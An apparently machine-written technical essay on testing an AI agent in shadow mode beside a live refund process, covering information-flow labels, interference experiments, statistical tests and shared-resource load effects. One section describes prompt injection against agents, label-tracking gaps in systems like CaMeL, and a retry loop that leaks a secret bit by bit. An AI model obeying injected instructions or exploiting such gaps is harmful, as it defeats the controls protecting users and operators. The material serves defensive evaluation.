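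Finally, the firm can simulate every tool. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes a test of customer-support agents that avoided live tools because such tools limit the number of calls, might change real customer data and often have no isolated test version. The researchers took 281 tools from a production catalogue, kept their interfaces and had a language model write the tools' responses to fit each scenario. This removes the effects of reads as well as writes, but the agent works with invented responses, which may be wrong.

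| Design | Effects it blocks | Effects that can remain | Realism it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the output | The candidate's final answer | Tool calls of every kind; load | Little for a classifier; for an agent, the user's reply |
| Read-only tools | Writes through the firm's tools | Side effects of reads; load | Normal behaviour after an attempted write |
| Record proposed writes | Writes, if every job respects the setting | Side effects of reads; influence on people who see the proposals; load | The result of each write |
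| Real writes to a safe copy | Writes to the live system | Messages sent by the copy; reads from live services; load on shared machines | Customers' reactions, and anything the copy lacks |
| Simulated tools | Reads and writes on live services | Influence on people who see the log; load on shared machines | Real answers, delays and failures |

These designs work best together. The refund firm could let the agent read data through a gateway, record its proposed payments, and separately run a few hundred requests against a copy of the payment system.

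### Why agents are harder than classifiers

For a simple classifier, engineers need to control little more than the value it returns, but an agent can affect the world at every step, even when it is only looking something up.

Besides changing access records and request counters, a lookup may mark a message as read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that even a web search can have publicly visible effects, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics. They model a tool f as something that reads and writes a shared store of data d:

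f(d, arguments) = (d′, result)

A lookup is safe for a shadow stage if d′ is the same as d in every respect that could affect a protected outcome. Suppose the customer's photo of the broken lamp arrives in a shared inbox. The agent opens the message, the inbox marks it as read, and a clerk who works through unread messages never sees it. The customer is still waiting a week later, even though the agent wrote nothing through any tool that the firm would call a write tool. Engineers can look for such effects by comparing the store before and after each type of call, provided they include details like the "read" mark.

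The other difficulty is that an agent's next step often depends on the result of a write. Suppose the agent needs to ask the customer for a photo of the damage before deciding. In a shadow stage nobody sends the request, so no photo comes back. The clerk may have asked the customer a different question, such as "When did it arrive?", but the reply doesn't show the agent the damage.

GitHub's partial solution is to let an agent give a proposed issue a temporary name and use that name in later proposals, for example to add a comment to the issue. The job that carries out the writes replaces the name with the real issue number. This is enough when the next step only has to refer to the new item, but not when it depends on the result of an action, such as whether a payment went through. SSW, a software consultancy, points out that GitHub carries out these writes only at the end of a workflow,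 so a step that needs their results has to go into a separate workflow. A staged run produces no results for that second workflow to use.

A shadow stage cannot fully cover cases in which the agent needs a reply from the customer. Suppose the agent can decide 7,000 of a firm's 10,000 daily requests immediately but must ask the customer a question in the other 3,000. The log will contain complete decisions for the 7,000 and only an opening question for the rest. Even with perfect agreement on the 7,000, the firm would learn little about how the agent conducts a conversation.

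### Labels that follow the data

Barriers around tools do not control where the agent's output goes once it is in a log. *Information-flow control*, a method from security research, addresses this by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label along whenever a program copies or combines the data. *SPA* (2026) gives the integrity rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. With only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", anything made from at least one untrusted input is untrusted.

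Most work on language-model agents uses labels to defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In the basic version of Costa and colleagues' system, reading an untrusted email makes the agent's whole conversation untrusted. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the labels and, if the conversation is untrusted, blocks calls with serious consequences, such as payments. The check does not depend on the model recognising the attack.

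However, labels spread quickly. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet track precisely which inputs affected which parts of a model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's label can soon become too restrictive. FIDES, the full system by Costa and colleagues, therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and can return an answer as limited as "yes" or "no".

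Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With the checks, none succeeded, after the researchers excluded cases they thought the benchmark had scored wrongly. But the checks reduced the ordinary agent's success on banking tasks without attacks from 98.8% to 37.5%, and FIDES reached only 52.5%. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that two other agent designs resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with policy enforcement switched off, so resistance on this benchmark doesn't show that label checks were responsible.

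The refund firm could use the same method in its shadow stage by labelling everything its agent outputs as untrusted. Costa and colleagues instead trust the model and distrust outside data. The clerks' software would refuse anything labelled untrusted, while the agent could still read trusted data. Labels spread broadly under this method, which makes a working agent less useful. That would do little harm here because the firm doesn't want any of the agent's output to reach the clerks.

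The firm would still need to know which flows the labels cover. FIDES tracks direct flows of data but not flows through a program's choices, and its model leaves out timing. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive for a working agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a related flaw in CaMeL, another system that uses labels: it labels a variable only if the program actually changes it. In the refund firm, the flaw could work like this:

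1. The clerks' software sets "routine" to true for every order.
2. If the agent's log says "suspicious", the software changes "routine" to false and labels it untrusted.
3. If "routine" is true and has no untrusted label, the order moves to the front of the queue.

When the log doesn't contain "suspicious", the software skips the change in line 2, so "routine" stays true and never receives the label. The agent's decision moves the order up the queue, and the label check detects no error.

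Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes this gap. They give a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a probabilistic form of non-interference, including agents that write and run their own code. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. The language also has an explicit command for relabelling data, so a reviewer can find each place where a program makes an exception. In a shadow stage, the only exception should be promotion.

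This theorem is much closer to the definition that a shadow stage needs, but it does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes, or anything outside the software that tracks the labels. Garby and colleagues show how an ordinary retry loop outside CaMeL's tracking could leak a secret one bit at a time by repeatedly running the same program and noting whether the system blocked it.

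The tracking does not cover people either. *PerMIT* (2026) proves that untrusted data in an agent's long-term memory has no further effect on its behaviour, as long as everything the user saw and decided on screen stays the same. In the refund firm, what the clerk sees could change. If she reads "approve" in the agent's log and then approves the refund herself, her decision enters the order system as trusted data.

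## How to test whether the separation holds

Once the refund firm has built its barriers, it can run the agent and watch whether the clerks' decisions and delays change, but this can't show with certainty whether the agent interferes. Tschantz and colleagues consider *black-box* analyses, which use a system's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. They prove that any such analysis that ever reports interference is wrong about some system, as is any that ever reports non-interference.

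The proof of the first theorem uses a kind of recording. Suppose an evaluator sends a series of agent outputs into the firm's system, watches the clerks' screens and concludes that the agent interferes. Someone could build a second system that shows the same screens in the same order whatever it receives. The agent cannot interfere in this system because its outputs don't affect the screens, but the evaluator would see the same screens as before and wrongly reach the same conclusion.

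For the second theorem, suppose the tester concludes that the agent does not interfere. Someone could build another system that behaves identically in every test she ran but would have shown the clerks a different screen if the agent's first output had been different. She would reach the same conclusion about that system and be wrong. The proof requires only that the agent has at least two possible outputs and the clerks at least two possible screens. In practice, the output she never tried could be a very long log entry that fills a shared disk.

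Both theorems hold even if the evaluator sees every input and output. She also gets only one run, because she can't restart the customers and clerks.

Statistics largely solves the first problem. Suppose the firm tosses a coin in each of 20 hours to decide whether the agent runs, and the clerks' average wait exceeds 2.2 seconds in every hour when the agent runs and in no others. If the agent had no effect on the waits, the chance of their matching all 20 tosses would be about one in a million.

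The second problem is harder because random assignment can't test outputs that the agent never produced. The evaluator can show that the outputs she tried probably have little effect, but she has to know how the system works to judge the rest. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that showing non-interference would require a theory of how the system operates and a proof within that theory.

The researchers studied Google's advertising from outside, whereas the refund firm owns most of its system and can inspect it. If the agent's log is on a disk that the clerks' software never uses, no log entry, however long, can fill the clerks' disk. Inspection can therefore rule out interference from outputs that nobody has tested, but only through connections the firm knows about. Testing is mainly useful for finding connections the firm doesn't know about.

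### Listing shared resources and write paths

The firm can make two lists. The first contains every network address the agent can reach, every key it holds, and every disk and outside account it uses. For the second, the firm works backwards from the protected outcomes and lists everything that fills a clerk's screen, orders the queue or sends the customer a reply. Anything on both lists is a shared dependency. The firm also lists everything the agent can change, including access times and request counters.

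To check the first list, the firm can record the agent's network connections for a day and look for addresses missing from the list. For each shared item, the firm should then write down how an effect would show up, such as a longer wait or an older copy of an order, so that the other tests can look for these signs.

A list can't show how large an effect is, and it leaves out whatever nobody thought of, such as two outside services that might run on the same provider's machines. People are also easy to forget, so the list should name everyone who can open the agent's log.

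### Planting marked records

The firm can also add a long random string to everything the agent outputs and then search the live databases, caches, emails and clerks' notes for it. Tschantz and colleagues call such a mark a *nonce* and describe older uses of the same technique. Mapmakers put false streets on their maps to catch copyists, and investigators gave each suspected leaker a different version of a secret. Google once planted unusual search results and later found that Bing was showing them too. The refund firm could use different marks for log entries, proposed payments and error messages, so that any mark found in live data also shows how it got there.

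This evidence is stronger when the mark rarely appears by accident. Tschantz and colleagues searched 397,361 collected adverts and found that about 1 in 200 mentioned New York, but only about 1 in 13,000 contained any of four words such as "gay" or "lesbian". An advert with one of those four words is therefore much stronger evidence that Google used a visitor's profile than one that mentions New York. A long random string almost never appears by accident, so the firm needs to find it only once.

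If the search finds nothing, the firm should plant a mark in a live test order to check that the search works. Searching only a sample of the records adds another uncertainty. *Missing data as data* gives the "rule of three": if an event does not occur in n reports, a 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. If 30,000 randomly chosen live records contain no mark, as many as 1 in 10,000 live records could still have one, equivalent to one request a day at this firm. Searching all the records removes the sampling error.

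Marks detect the agent's influence only when its text is copied. If a clerk reads the agent's "approve" and then approves the request, no mark appears in the clerk's decision. Marks also can't show that the agent has slowed down a database, and they are lost when a program converts the agent's entry into a "routine" flag.

### Replacing the output with random output

To detect these other content effects, the firm can randomize the agent's logged decisions. The agent keeps running as usual, but for each request, software replaces its logged decision with "approve" or "refuse" at random. Unlike the agent's own decision, the random one does not depend on the order. If the separation holds, the clerks will approve about 10% of requests whether the logged decision is "approve" or "refuse".

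Suppose instead that clerks copy the log in a share f of cases and otherwise decide as before. Their approval rates are then

f + (1 − f) × 10% when the log says "approve", and (1 − f) × 10% when it says "refuse".

The difference between the two rates is f, so the test directly measures how often clerks copy the log. If they copy it in 2% of cases, they approve 11.8% of the first group and 9.8% of the second.

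If there is a leak, this test gives clerks worse advice than the agent's own, so the firm should run it first on a test copy of the system and then on a small number of live requests. The firm could also swap entries between requests, so that order 17 gets what the agent wrote about order 52. Swapped entries look realistic but are unrelated to the case. However, they may contain another customer's details, which a leak would expose.

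Ordinary decisions, random or not, won't reveal a fault that only an unusual output triggers. The firm should add deliberately strange ones, such as empty entries, broken formatting, text that looks like a command, and entries of the maximum length. The test also leaves the agent's lookups unchanged. If the agent slows the database by reading long customer histories, it does so in both groups, so comparing them won't reveal the slowdown. To test for this, the firm could replace the agent with a script that makes few lookups in some hours and many in others.

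### Switching the candidate on and off

To measure load effects, the firm compares runs with the agent switched off to runs with the agent on but producing blank output. In the first case, the software that copies requests to the agent also has to be off, since copying may cause delay.

Choosing at random which requests the agent processes can hide a load effect completely. Suppose clerks wait 2.0 seconds for an order when the agent is off and 2.3 seconds when it processes every request. If it processes a random half, the database has about half the extra work, and clerks wait about 2.15 seconds whether or not the agent processes their request. A comparison of the two groups therefore shows no difference.

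Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, describe a case of this at Netflix. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the company limited the data rate of its videos, and congestion fell. But when the researchers limited a random fraction of the traffic on a congested network, the limit seemed to make matters slightly worse.

They then used two very similar links to the same internet provider. For five days and about 14 million viewing sessions, they limited 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. Within each link, limited sessions had 5% *lower* throughput (the rate at which data arrived) than unlimited ones. But limited sessions on the first link had 12% *higher* throughput than unlimited sessions on the second, and unlimited sessions on the first link had 16% higher throughput than those on the second. The limit had relieved congestion across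 the whole first link, which a comparison within that link could not show.

Let μ_T(p) be the average outcome for requests that the agent processes when it processes a share p of them, and μ_C(p) the average for the rest. In the refund example, the three quantities that Spang and colleagues distinguish are:

- difference within the test: μ_T(0.5) − μ_C(0.5) = 2.15 − 2.15 = 0 seconds
- spillover onto the other requests: μ_C(0.5) − μ_C(0) = 2.15 − 2.0 = 0.15 seconds
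- total effect: μ_T(1) − μ_C(0) = 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3 seconds

The firm needs to measure the total effect, so it has to turn everything that shares the database on or off together. It can do this by running two isolated copies of the order system and connecting the agent to only one. Closely matched copies are hard to find. Netflix had thousands of links, but only two were suitable, and the share of sessions with interrupted playback differed by 20% between them even before the experiment began. The copies must also be separate. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) considers servers that receive work from a balancer, which always chooses the shortest queue. Two copies behind the same balancer are not isolated, because speeding up some servers draws work away from the others.

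Randomising time is usually easier. In a *switchback* experiment, the agent is on for everyone in some blocks of time, such as hours, and off for everyone in the rest. The main weakness is *carryover*, in which one block affects the next. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the formal discussion of this risk to Cochran in 1939. At the refund firm, a queue that builds up while the agent is on may still be there ten minutes after the agent is switched off. The "off" hour then looks slower than it should, which hides part of the effect.

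The firm can reduce carryover by discarding the first minutes of each block or by using longer blocks. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derives an optimal design that randomises at intervals about as long as the carryover, so every two hours if an effect persists for two hours. For network software, Spang and colleagues consider day-long blocks a reasonably cautious start. However, longer blocks yield fewer data points in the same period, because each block provides roughly one. In an example from *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026), 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks provide only 20 independent assignments.

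Liu and Zhong also give a test for how long carryover lasts. The firm checks whether effects persist beyond a short period, then beyond longer ones, and stops at the first period after which the data show no further carryover. The result is a lower bound, so the firm might learn that carryover lasts at least ten minutes, but not when it ends.

### The permutation test

The firm then has to decide whether the difference between "on" and "off" hours could be due to chance. A *permutation test* can check this without assuming that waiting times follow a particular distribution. If the agent has no effect, each hour would have had the same waiting time with the agent on or off, so the "on" and "off" labels are arbitrary. The test repeatedly rearranges these labels and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

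Suppose the firm randomly chooses three of six hours for the agent to run. Average waits are 2.3, 2.5 and 2.4 seconds with the agent on and 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 seconds with it off, so the means differ by 0.3 seconds. There are 20 ways to choose three hours out of six, and only the actual choice gives a difference of at least 0.3. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent has no effect, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

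In general, for n outcomes y and a statistic s, such as the difference between the means, Tschantz and colleagues define

p = (number of permutations π for which s(π(y)) ≥ s(y)) / n!

When the data cover many hours, a computer can use a random sample of B permutations. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the p-value by counting how many of them give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, adding 1, and dividing by B + 1. With 999 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

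Very small experiments cannot produce strong evidence. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an earlier study of Google's ads used only three browsers, so its p-value could not have been below 1/3! (about 0.17).

The permutations must match the way the firm randomised. If it randomised hours, it has to rearrange whole hours, even if each contains hundreds of requests. If effects carry over from one hour to the next, rearranging single hours creates sequences whose outcomes nobody can infer from the data. Liu and Zhong therefore divide the timetable into sections in advance and use only those that turned out to be entirely "on" or entirely "off". They drop the start of each section, then rearrange whole sections.

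The permutation test rarely gives a false positive even when units affect one another, which is why Tschantz and colleagues chose it for browsers that all interacted with Google. It can still miss an effect that is equal in both groups, so it doesn't solve the problem of the shared database.

### Comparing two groups that are both off

An A/A test runs the whole procedure with the agent off in both groups. It shows how much outcomes vary on their own and whether the analysis raises too many false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 should appear significant by chance.

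Tschantz and colleagues ran 20 such comparisons, each between two groups of five browsers that they had treated identically. Three versions of the permutation test each gave one significant difference. The commonly used chi-squared test, which treats every advert as independent, gave 12. Adverts in the same browser tend to resemble one another, so 250 adverts from five browsers contain much less information than 250 independent ones. The refund firm would make the same mistake if it switched the agent by the hour and then analysed every request as independent.

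Spang and colleagues left both Netflix links without a limit for a week and then analysed the data as if they had run an experiment. Switchback timetables gave no false alarms, but before-and-after comparisons gave false alarms for most measures, probably because weekends differ from weekdays. The refund firm should therefore not compare March without the agent to April with it.

The firm can run this check on records from before the agent existed, trying thousands of imaginary timetables with almost no effort. It should also do a short live run, because the switching mechanism may have effects of its own.

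### Overloading and crashing the candidate

A test at normal load may miss a threshold. Suppose clerks wait 2.3 seconds with one copy of the agent running, 2.6 with two, 3.5 with five and 9 with ten. If their software shows an outdated version of the order when the wait passes five seconds, a test with one copy would miss a problem that appears with ten. The firm should increase the load in steps, on a test system or in quiet hours, and stop when delays reach a limit it has set in advance.

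Increasing the load in steps can also reveal who is affected. LinkedIn uses the method of Han and colleagues to screen its marketplace experiments as it gives a new feature to more users. The method tests whether users whose own treatment stayed the same between two steps saw their outcomes change more if the people around them received the feature. If the refund firm's clerks used several database servers, the firm could apply this method by comparing clerks whose server became busier with clerks whose server did not. If all clerks use one server, they all have the same exposure, so the firm has to randomise by time.

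For the crash test, the firm stops the agent in the middle of a lookup, fills its disk, makes the gateway hang and blocks the log. The clerks should notice nothing. A common fault would be that the live software waits for the log to confirm an entry. The firm should also watch the restart, because an agent that retries 300 unfinished requests at once may cause more load than the crash did. These tests don't cover failures that nobody anticipated.

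### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the firm runs the random-output test for one day, with 5,000 requests in each group. Clerks approve 530 requests (10.6%) when the log shows "approve" and 500 (10.0%) when it shows "refuse". The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.32), but its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, so clerks could still be copying the log in 1.6% of cases, or 160 requests a day.

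*Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) notes that a non-significant result may mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. A firm that relies on such results has an incentive to test as little as possible.

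An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, so the firm must show that any effect is smaller than its equivalence margin. Let D be the true difference, D̂ the measured one, SE its standard error and δ the margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests, tries to reject both "D is −δ or lower" and "D is δ or higher". With each test at the 5% level, the firm passes only if

(D̂ + δ)/SE > 1.645 and (D̂ − δ)/SE < −1.645.

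As *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains, passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval lie between −δ and δ. With a margin of 0.5 points, the one-day test fails because its interval extends to 1.6. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect that matters. Only an increase in waiting times is harmful, so the firm needs only the second test.

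### How many requests the firm needs

Suppose clerks approve a share p of requests, the agent truly has no effect, and the firm wants a 90% chance of passing. Each group then needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.645)² / δ²

requests. One 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The other comes from the 10% risk of failing by bad luck, which is split between the two sides. For p = 0.10 and δ = 0.005, this gives about 78,000 requests per group. The two groups together need 156,000 requests, or 16 days at 10,000 a day.

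| Outcome | Usual rate | Margin | Requests per group | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, randomising requests | 10% | 0.5 points | 78,000 | 16 days |
| Approvals, randomising requests | 10% | 0.1 points | 1.95 million | 390 days |
| Rare harm, randomising requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 216,000 | 43 days |
| Approvals, randomising hours | 10% | 0.5 points | 143,000 | 29 days |

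The second row uses the margin the firm originally wanted, ten approvals a day. A margin one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many requests, so the test would take over a year. A margin of 0.5 points is feasible but allows up to 50 extra refunds a day. The firm therefore has to rely on inspection to rule out smaller effects.

For a rare harm, such as wrongly locking a customer's account, even 43 days is only enough to show that the rate has not doubled. The formula is also approximate here, because each group would contain only about 22 cases.

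A real effect makes the test harder to pass, even when the effect is within the margin. If the agent's output changes the approval rate by 0.2 points, the 16-day test has only about a 63% chance of passing. The firm should plan to collect more data than the formula requires unless it has good reason to expect no effect at all.

The fourth row applies to the on/off test. The firm receives about 417 requests an hour, and requests in the same hour resemble one another slightly because they share the same staff, promotions and faults. If the correlation between them is 0.002, the number of requests needed rises by a factor of

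1 + (417 − 1) × 0.002 ≈ 1.83,

and the test grows from 16 days to about 29. A correlation of 0.002 sounds negligible, but it means that the underlying approval rate typically varies by about 1.3 points from hour to hour. Discarding the first ten minutes of each hour to limit carryover lengthens the test to about 32 days. The firm can estimate the correlation from old records before it sets the duration.

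Random-output tests can still randomise single requests if a log entry can affect only the decision on its own request. If one entry can affect other requests, for example by reordering the queue, these tests need time blocks too.

### A test protocol

For the refund firm, a reasonable order would be:

1. Write down the protected outcomes, margins, block length, stopping limits and method of analysis before collecting data.
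2. List the shared resources and write paths, check the list against the agent's recorded connections, and remove every connection that the agent doesn't need.
3. On a test system, plant marks, try strange outputs, raise the load and crash the agent.
4. Run the analysis on old records with imaginary timetables, then do a short live run with the agent off throughout. If there are too many false alarms, correct the method before going on.
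5. Switch the live agent on and off by the hour for about 32 days, with blank output. Begin with a few "on" hours, because a load effect would reach every clerk.
6. Replace the agent's output at random for at least 16 days and keep searching live data for marks.
7. Pass the agent only if the confidence interval for every tested outcome lies within its margin, no mark has appeared in live data, and inspection has found no route to outcomes with a margin of zero.

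Requiring every outcome to pass makes a false pass less likely but a false failure more likely. With three independent outcomes and a 90% chance of passing each, a harmless agent passes all three only 73% of the time. The firm should compensate by collecting more data, not by widening the margins after seeing the results.

A pass applies only to the system as the firm tested it. These events should trigger a rerun:

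| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new version, a new tool or permission to write longer outputs | Strange and random outputs, overload, on/off test |
| The clerks' software, a database, a cache, a load balancer or an outside service changes | Resource list, marks, crash and overload tests, on/off test |
| Traffic exceeds the highest load tested | Overload and on/off tests |
| More people or programs gain access to the agent's log | Resource list, marks, random outputs |
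| A mark appears in live data, or approvals or delays change without explanation | Switch the agent off, find the route, then repeat everything |

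## When the candidate and the live process share resources

An agent with no permission to act still uses processors, databases, language models and people's time. If the live process depends on the same resources, the agent can slow it down, make some of its calls fail or change what its models output. Firms accept shared dependencies because a second copy of everything costs money. Some of these dependencies do little harm, but others cause trouble at loads that look safe.

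### Capacity

Suppose the refund firm's order server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 60, from clerks and from customers checking their orders. If requests arrive at random, need varying amounts of work (exponentially distributed, in the standard model) and wait in a single queue, the mean time between a request's arrival and its answer is

T = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and λ the number that arrive. Here T is 1/(100 − 60) = 0.025 seconds, or 25 ms. The work takes 10 ms of that, and the rest is waiting.

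Now the firm copies a third of this traffic to the candidate, which runs on the same server. The server receives 80 requests a second, a third more than before, and T doubles to 50 ms. The share of requests that take longer than 200 ms grows even more, from about 0.03% to 1.8%. Yet the server is still idle 20% of the time, and a chart of its processor use would look healthy.

If the firm copies all the traffic, 120 requests arrive each second and the server completes 100, so the queue grows by 20 requests a second. After one minute, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a customer who opens an order waits about 12 seconds.

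The formula slightly underestimates the delay here because it assumes that requests arrive independently. If each copy reaches the server with its original and queues right behind it, copying a third of the traffic raises the mean time for a live request to 60 ms, rather than the 50 ms the formula gives.

The simplest remedy is a second server for the candidate. If that costs too much, the firm can have the server take live requests first, so that a live request waits for at most one copy that is already in progress. The same model gives these averages:

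| Arrangement | Requests per second | Mean time for a live request |
|---|---|---|
| No copies | 60 | 25 ms |
| A third copied, one queue | 80 | 50 ms |
| Half copied, one queue | 90 | 100 ms |
| All copied, one queue | 120 | Grows without limit |
| A third copied, live requests first | 80 | 30 ms |
| All copied, live requests first | 120 | 35 ms |
| Copies on a separate server | 60 | 25 ms |

Giving the live process priority protects it well, even when the server is overloaded. But the copies sent to the candidate still pile up, so the firm has to drop some of them. It will drop the most during the busiest hours, so the candidate's log will contain too few cases from when clerks are under pressure.

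Separate servers don't prevent interference if the program that copies the requests waits for the candidate. nginx, a widely used web server, can send a copy of each request to a second server. *Performance issue of "ngx_http_mirror_module"* (安格, 2017) describes a case in which the live application could process 600 requests a second and the second server only 100. Replies to customers were late, even though the slow server should have had no effect on the live one.

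This is one user's report, but the documentation of Apache APISIX, a gateway program with a similar function, explains how such a delay can arise. The gateway handles the copy as part of the original request, so a long delay in the copy can block the original. By default, it allows 60 seconds each for connecting, sending and reading. The documentation shows how to cut these limits to 2 seconds, which reduces the damage but does not remove it, because 2 seconds is still 80 times the 25 ms that a request normally takes in the example above. Copying from a record that the live process has already written avoids the wait.

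### Rate limits

A *rate limit*, a cap on how much of a service a customer may use per minute, has no effect until the customer reaches it, whereas a server slows down before it fails. Suppose a provider lets the refund firm send a million tokens (pieces of words) a minute to a language model, and the firm's live software uses 600,000 to translate customers' messages for the clerks. The agent can use the other 400,000 without affecting the translations. If it tries to use 500,000, the total is 1.1 million, and a provider that refuses calls regardless of which program sent them will reject about 9% of the translations. Immediately retrying each refused call makes this worse.

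Giving the agent its own access key may not avoid the problem because, according to OpenAI's documentation page *rate limits*, the limits apply to organisations and projects. Choosing a different model for the agent may not help either, since some families of models share one limit. In *Question Regarding TPM Limits Across Separate Environment API Keys*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer with one key for live use and another for testing asks whether a test could use up the live system's allowance. Another user replies that once an organisation reaches its limit for a class of models, everyone in it gets errors until the allowance refills. The reply isn't official, but it agrees with the documentation.

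The same user suggests setting a lower limit on individual projects. For the refund firm, the agent's limit should be the capacity left over in the live process's busiest minute, not in an average one. If the translations peak at 850,000 tokens a minute, the agent should get no more than 150,000.

OpenAI also sets a monthly limit for each organisation, which takes longer to reach. If the live process normally uses 60% of it and the agent uses another 60%, the firm reaches the limit on the 25th of a 30-day month. An on/off test that ends after two weeks would not detect this. Jobs submitted for later processing also have a limit, and their tokens count against it until the job is complete. A large overnight run of the agent could therefore keep the live process's overnight job out of the queue.

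### Caches

A cache keeps copies of recently used data where software can reach them quickly. When it is full, it discards something to make room, often the data that has gone unused the longest.

Suppose a clerk's lookup takes 5 ms if the order is in the cache and 100 ms if it isn't, and 80% of lookups find the order there. The average is 24 ms. The agent then starts reading long customer histories, which clerks rarely open, and these push recent orders out of the cache. If only 60% of the clerks' lookups now find the order in the cache, their average rises to 43 ms. Twice as many of their lookups also go to the database, which lengthens its queue.

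The agent can also make the clerks faster. If it opens each order shortly before a clerk does, the clerks might find 95% of orders in the cache, and their average time to open an order would fall to about 10 ms. Nobody will complain, but the agent has still changed the protected outcome, and the improvement will disappear when the firm switches the agent off.

A shared cache also distorts measurements of the candidate. If the agent opens each order just after a clerk, it finds nearly all of them in the cache and appears to need 5 ms per lookup. After promotion, no clerk opens the order first, so lookups take longer. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, warns that when live traffic is copied to a new version, a shared cache can inflate the cache hit rate and so invalidate the new version's performance figures.

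The firm can avoid both effects by giving the agent its own cache. Because this cache starts empty, the agent's first lookups all go to the database, so the firm should increase the number of lookups gradually.

The chapter's advice on small releases applies to shared resources in general. A faulty new version can also harm the old one, so comparing the two may not reveal the fault. Google therefore recommends using absolute targets as well. If the refund firm requires clerks' lookups to average less than 30 ms, it will notice the rise to 43 ms even if the agent's lookups have slowed just as much.

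The guidance also describes how the new version can affect the old one through a customer. The new version answers the customer's first request, the answer changes what the customer asks next, and the second request goes to the old version. In the refund firm, this could happen once the agent settles 1% of requests alone. The agent might ask a customer for a photo of a broken lamp, and the photo might then go to a clerk, whose case would have looked different without it. Sending all of a customer's requests to the same side prevents this. Google also strongly advises against testing several new versions at once, because their effects can get mixed up.

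### Language models that process requests together

Suppose the refund firm runs one language model on its own server. The live software uses it to summarise each customer's message for the clerks, and the agent uses it to decide on refunds. Even if the server has spare capacity and no text passes between the software and the agent, the agent can change the wording of a clerk's summary.

In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explained how. A server processes several requests together as a *batch*, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests it has at that moment. Most of a model's work consists of long sums, which the server divides among the cores of a graphics processor. The programs that do this, called *kernels*, may divide a sum differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of the additions, and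 the order matters because the processor rounds each intermediate result. An extreme example is

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

Inside a model, the differences are tiny. Occasionally, though, two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, and a tiny difference changes which one the model selects. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may then be different too.

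Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always select the most likely token. The most common answer occurred 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a user can get different answers to the same request because other users' requests to the server vary. Researchers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a processor's cores finish, but the server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same set of requests. In the refund firm, the other requests include the agent's.

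Long answers are more likely to change than short ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests with 512-token answers, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged almost at once. If the live software asks the model only for a one-word category, the agent will seldom change the result. It is more likely to change a long summary, though often only in wording.

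The effect on the quality of answers is less clear. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 settings. The settings differed in the type and number of processors as well as in batch size, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of other requests. With more precise arithmetic, the variation almost vanished. None of these studies suggests that larger batches make answers systematically worse. A firm that uses an outside provider already shares batches with other customers whose load it can't control, so one more agent probably adds little, but on the firm's own server the agent may account for half of every batch.

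The batch effect is mainly a load effect, because the agent's text is not used to compute the clerk's summary. But an agent that writes longer answers stays in the batch longer, so its outputs can still have some influence.

#### What it costs to remove the effect

*Batch-invariant* kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. With them, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. They are slower because they cannot always divide each sum in the fastest way. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 answers with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version of the batch-invariant ones.

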